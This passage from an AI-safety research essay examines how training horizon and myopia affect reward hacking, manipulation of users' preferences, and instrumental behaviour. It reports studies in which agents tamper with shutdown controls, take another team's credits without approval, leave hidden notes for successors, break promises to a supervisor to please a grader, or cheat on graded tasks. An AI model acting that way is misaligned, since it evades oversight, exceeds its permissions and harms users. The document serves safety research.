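| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting the hack |
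| 4 | Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator still bring reward |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates rewards as usual | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments used the second method, and the frozen model is an example of the fourth. Comparing the two supports that part of the ordering in one task, but nobody has tested the full ordering. Heath treats the steady loss of safety as a conjecture and leaves tests of the fourth and fifth methods to future work.

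The third method shows that predictions are not always safer than outcomes. Traders betting on the reward in the loan task might notice the hidden hints about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to score well. If the market predicted the measured reward perfectly, the ideal-approval theorem would apply, and the one-step agent would follow the policy with the highest measured reward, even if that policy included hacks. The first two methods are safer only if the overseer fails to foresee the reward from a hack, or foresees it and disapproves.

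An experimenter can test whether the approval score depends on outcomes by replaying the same state and action with a different continuation, for example by replacing the frozen model. If the score changes, it depends on later events, and M understates how far the training signal reaches. This test would miss scores based on an accurate forecast. To detect those, the experimenter has to compare the approval scores with each action's value under both the measured reward and the intended one.

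### Work that one agent leaves for another

Coordination through marks in a shared environment is called stigmergy. Ants follow pheromone trails left by other ants, and *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019) gives the example of termites, which may take several generations to build a nest. Each insect responds to traces of other insects' actions when it finds them in the right conditions, so none needs a plan of the nest. Software agents can leave similar traces in files, notes or changes to a program.

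A trace can be as simple as a single bit. In an example from *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an agent carries goods between a loading point and an unloading point but has no internal memory to tell it which way to go, so it uses a bit stored in the environment. The agent sets the bit when it unloads, and while the bit is set it goes right until it reaches the loading point.

A trace can change the state from which the agent starts, though it does not lengthen the agent's horizon. Suppose a reward hack needs five unrewarded preparations and a sixth step that brings the reward. An agent that must take all six steps itself needs a horizon of at least M = 6 to count that reward, but M = 1 is enough if it finds the preparations already complete.

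A fully myopic agent will not sacrifice reward to make those preparations for its successors. The preparations can still build up by chance, as by-products of rewarded work, or because agents earn reward for leaving notes. If each of the five preparations has an independent 1% chance of happening at each step and lasts until a reset, there is only about a 1% chance that all five will be in place by the end of a 50-step episode. In a world that runs for 1,000 steps without a reset, all five will almost certainly be in place by the end. A myopic agent can then take the reward immediately, even though no agent worked towards it.

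Simulations confirm that traces can coordinate agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), simulated agents search for pellets and carry them home while updating a shared map of digital pheromone. The strength ρ of each mark changes according to

ρ(t + 1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β

where β is the amount added and α is the rate of decay. What an agent adds fades to (1 − α)^k of its original strength after k steps, just as a discount factor reduces the weight of a reward k steps ahead. With α = 0.1, about 35% remains after ten steps. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), agents combine their own memories with traces that record food, hazards, social encounters and exploration.

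Both simulations study coordination rather than short-sightedness, so they do not show how much traces can achieve without foresight. A more direct test would set γ = 0 and vary how long the traces last. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had shared messages, but those agents were not designed to be myopic.

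To block this route, an experimenter has to reset both the world and any storage the agents can write to whenever one agent replaces another. Replacing the agent alone is not enough, because if every agent is an identical exact solver with M = 1, a series of new agents in a lasting world behaves just like one agent that keeps running. Further runs can preserve only the notes or only the changes to the world, to show which matters. Replacing the notes with scrambled ones of the same length would show whether the agents use the information in them or merely respond to finding a note.

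### Recommenders that optimise only the next click

Past actions can also have lasting effects on people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for engagement over a whole run. The simulated users chose items according to their current preferences, which then moved towards what the users expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

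The long-horizon recommender moved most users to one region of the range of possible preferences. The next-click recommender had a similar but much weaker effect, even though it had no incentive to change anyone's future preferences. It offered what was engaging at the time, the users adapted, and it then chose items to suit their new preferences. Readers in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues also changed under ordinary training.

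Preferences drift even when recommendations aren't chosen to please users, so Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a baseline. They measured how engaging each recommender's items were to users at the time, and how engaging the same items would have been under two other sets of preferences. The table gives average totals per run.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Next click | Long horizon | Next click, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
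|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The difference between the first and last rows indicates how much of the engagement depended on changing the users. It is 3.70 for the next-click recommender and 8.58 for the long-horizon one. By this measure, the short horizon removed more than half of the effect.

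The penalised recommenders also earned reward for items that suited the other two sets of preferences. The penalty reduced the difference to 3.10 for the next-click recommender and 0.71 for the long-horizon one. Looking ahead helped the long-horizon recommender avoid changes that the next-click recommender could not take into account. A short horizon removes both the motive to manipulate users and any reason to prevent later harm.

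These numbers come from simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change its users. A horizon sweep in such a setting needs the same starting users in every run and a random recommender as a baseline. It should also record whether the recommender being tested ever passes over the most engaging item available. An exact solver with M = 1 never does this, so any change in its users is a side effect. A recommender that repeatedly gives up engagement now and gains more after its users change may be planning for that gain.

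## What sweeps on simple agents say about trained models

In most of the sweeps so far, experimenters set γ or M directly. A trained language model has no such setting, so they have to infer from its behaviour how far ahead it looks, and they have no known value to compare with the thresholds for simple agents.

### Why a language model has no single γ

The training process has settings that resemble γ and M, but their meaning depends on the size of a step. When Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini with M = 1, one step was a whole written answer, so the training was fully myopic when measured in answers but far-sighted when measured in tokens. The training horizon, measured either way, does not determine how far ahead the trained model's goals reach.

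A discounted sum of rewards may also be the wrong description of the model's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the theorems about power-seeking assume such a sum, which limits what they show about other kinds of agent. A language agent plans and acts on an objective that a user states in ordinary words, and that objective often has its own deadline. The same model may need to look days ahead to book one user's Friday flight and indefinitely far ahead to keep another user's website running. Tarsney's own analysis gives agents a utility for final outcomes and no discount factor, so there is no γ to lower, and power is still useful for a wide range of goals.

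A language model also starts reinforcement learning with habits it learned in pretraining, without any reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes pretraining as learning to simulate a distribution of writers. Many of those writers plan far ahead, and a model may pick up their long-range concerns. Reinforcement learning then rewards outcomes, which strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. The essay argues that such reasoning tends to lead to gathering resources and self-preservation, whatever the final goal.

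Redwood Research separates how strongly training selects for a pattern of thought from how likely that pattern was beforehand. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates why the starting point matters with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training favours patterns that are already common. In contrast, value iteration finds the same values wherever it starts, provided it runs until they settle.

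The horizon could also differ between kinds of task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, unless the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. If foresight generalizes in the same way, a model that learned to plan far ahead on long coding jobs might seem short-sighted in conversation but still plan far ahead in short tasks that resemble coding jobs. Measuring its horizon in conversation would then give the wrong answer for those tasks.

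A trained model's horizon may also change during a single run, whereas a solver's γ and reward function stay fixed. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn that an agent's goals may shift gradually when it works for a long time without supervision, even if its user specified them well.

### Testing a language model for foresight

In one proposed test, an experimenter asks a model to choose at random between two replies. Both begin with a harmless token, but one ends with an offensive token. A model that avoids the first token of the offensive reply appears to be looking ahead. As a control, the experimenter asks for the first token alone. If the bias is weaker in the control, the offensive ending probably causes it.

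A defender of the test argues that what such a bias would show depends on how the model was trained and prompted. If the prompt describes an AI that never says anything offensive, a model trained only to predict the next token could show the bias and still be myopic. If the model was instead rewarded at the end of each conversation, the bias would more likely be a sign of non-myopic thinking. A critic replies that in both cases the model avoids tokens that would naturally lead to offensive ones, so the behaviour should count as myopic in both or in neither.

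A small calculation supports the critic's doubts about the test. Suppose polite writers choose the offensive reply 2% of the time. The most accurate prediction for that reply's opening token is then also 2%. A predictor that optimizes only for accuracy on the current token will therefore rarely produce that opening, even though it gives no weight to what comes later, because it imitates writers who did think ahead.

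Evidence that a predictor is not myopic would have to show it making a less accurate prediction now because this made later tokens easier to predict. The learners in the two-number test by Krueger and colleagues made this kind of sacrifice under population-based training. A model trained on whole conversations makes no such sacrifice when it avoids the opening, because the reward already covers the entire conversation. The bias would show that the model looks ahead within an episode, as its training encouraged, but not whether it takes into account what happens after the episode ends.

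### What METR's time horizon measures

The evaluator METR publishes a "time horizon" for language models, which is easy to confuse with the horizon of a myopic agent. METR's figure measures ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, whereas the horizon M determines which rewards count in an agent's choice.

An agent's time horizon in METR's sense can differ from M by any amount. A one-step agent (M = 1) with ideal approval makes optimal choices however long the task is, so its time horizon could be very long. An incompetent agent that valued the next century as much as the next minute could fail at every task longer than a minute.

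A model's METR time horizon may still be related in practice to how far ahead its motives reach. Developers who want models to finish longer jobs may reward them for results that take longer to arrive, which could also teach the models to care about later results. A longer METR time horizon is not evidence that a model has a far-sighted motive, but it makes any such motive more dangerous because the model can better act on it.

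### Instrumental shortcuts in short tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often language-model agents take instrumental actions that break instructions. It used seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to finish and submit analyses before its virtual machine closes, and it can either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval.

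Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had used the shortcut. After two manual corrections, the count of runs with a shortcut was 86, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases.

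The versions changed one feature at a time, so the experimenters could compare their effects.

| Version | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added | Success described as critical | −0.5 |
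| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

This pattern is close to what a simple calculation of incentives would predict. Let V be the value of finishing the task and c the agent's reluctance to break a rule. When the official route works, it is worth V and the shortcut is worth V − c, so raising V gives the agent no reason to switch. When the official route is blocked, it is worth nothing, and the shortcut is better if V is greater than c. Permission lowers c, and making the shortcut useless removes its benefit. Higher stakes should also matter when the official route is blocked, but the benchmark did not test that combination.

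The arithmetic does not predict how often the models take the shortcut. Even with the official route blocked, they took it in only 37 of 210 runs. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 made the forbidden transfer. An experimenter can choose c for a simulated agent, but for a language model, training determines both c and whether the model makes this kind of trade-off at all.

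Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined what the agents did before taking a shortcut. They confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were directed at the task, and in 74 of those the agent tried the official route first. This suggests that the agents usually took shortcuts to finish the task. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

The benchmark cannot show how far ahead the models look, because every task is short and its versions differ only in the stakes their wording describes. Task length and the timing of benefits stay the same. An agent that tampers with a shutdown control to submit its analyses benefits within the same session, so an agent that cared about nothing after the session would have the same motive to tamper as a far-sighted one.

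One task comes closer to testing whether an agent cares about later sessions. The agent resolves support tickets and can leave hidden notes for its successors instead of using the approved handoff queue. The notes would be useful only after the session ends, but an agent might leave them simply because its assigned job includes keeping work continuous between shifts. This task was also not among the three with the most shortcuts. The researchers recommend longer time horizons for future work.

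### Training that teaches models to please a grader

Training may produce unwanted behaviour through reward-seeking, which does not depend on long tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically, so the researchers had to separate the grader's preferences from the developers'.

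The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that required a restricted tool, and each had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The difference between the copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader.

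| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both models were saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its abilities without safety training. The researchers also tested harmless coding habits, such as preferring one kind of loop to another. Across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more responsive to authority.

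A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes tests of the method on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time on a set of short Python tasks.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, and did not find the effect. Both results could hold if reward-seeking depends on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it receives, but we can't assume that every such training run produces it.

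The measurements also don't determine the model's horizon. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake could be entirely short-sighted, but one that seeks approval now to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later needs a long horizon. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, and both would produce the same difference in the table. According to Redwood Research, the classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, but several related motives are at least comparably plausible.

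### What many short episodes might select for

A designer who wants a myopic model might train it on many short episodes. Whether this is safer depends partly on how varied the episodes are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework across several models and training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can begin as a very rare pattern and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

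A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has a specialised habit that starts 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and a pattern becomes 1% more common relative to the rest each time it earns reward in an episode. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment, while each habit earns it only in its own. Training lasts 1,000 episodes in total.

| Number of environments | Episodes that reinforce each habit | Episodes that reinforce reward-seeking | Result |
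|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Habit still 1,000 times as common |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | Habit about 7 times as common |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Reward-seeking about 8 times as common |

Episode length does not matter in this example. But replacing a few long jobs with many short, varied ones increases the number of environments. This removes much of the direct reward for long-range planning while strengthening the pressure to work out what each grader rewards. The resulting model might give no weight to later episodes and still cheat within the current one. Thousands of nearly identical short episodes would not add this pressure, but they would teach a narrower range of skills.

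Short episodes may not keep out foresight either. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training can amplify traits the reward does not target. They describe the change with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, and its estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is as

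(covariance of the trait with reward) / (average reward)

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers involve planning beyond the present episode. These far-sighted answers receive an average reward of 0.6, and the others receive 0.5, perhaps because careful planners also write better code. The covariance between far-sightedness and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of far-sighted answers rises from 10% to about 11.8% after one round, even though the calculation includes no reward from later episodes. If far-sighted answers received the same reward as the others, their share would stay the same, and if planning wasted effort, their share would fall.

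### What simple simulations can and cannot show

In a simulation with an exact solver, the experimenter knows the agent's incentives and can change one without affecting anything else. If an agent blocks a camera at M = 12 but not at M = 11, the extra step of foresight caused the change. Experiments on language models rarely allow such a direct conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had to consider whether their agents misunderstood instructions, played a role, repeated associations from training or recognised that they were being tested. Højmark and colleagues had to train matched copies on opposite documents because a single belief could have changed the model's behaviour in several ways.

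Simple agents can also disprove general claims, even if they don't resemble language models. One exact solver that predicts a benefit from disabling its switch but leaves the switch alone is enough to show that foresight doesn't always produce a motive. The learners that cooperated at γ = 0 show that a low discount factor in training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Sweeps on simple agents can support claims about how likely a behaviour is in trained models only if the agents resemble those models. An exact solver has only the objective its programmer wrote, so its good behaviour is no evidence about how often trained models acquire other goals. The numerical thresholds do not apply to trained models either, because each is specific to one reward function in one small simulated world.

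Sweeps on simple agents may be better at predicting whether a behavior becomes more or less common in trained models than at predicting how common it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar gap between tests of language models and their use by the public. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests underestimated the rate. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The step from a gridworld to a language model is much larger, but the incentive arithmetic was similarly better at predicting which versions of *Instrumental Choices* would produce more shortcuts than at predicting how many.

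MONA gives a more direct comparison, because a shorter training horizon reduced multi-step reward hacking both in the gridworld and in Gemini. These results suggest that the effect runs in the same direction in language models, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, so they do not show where a threshold would lie in longer tasks.
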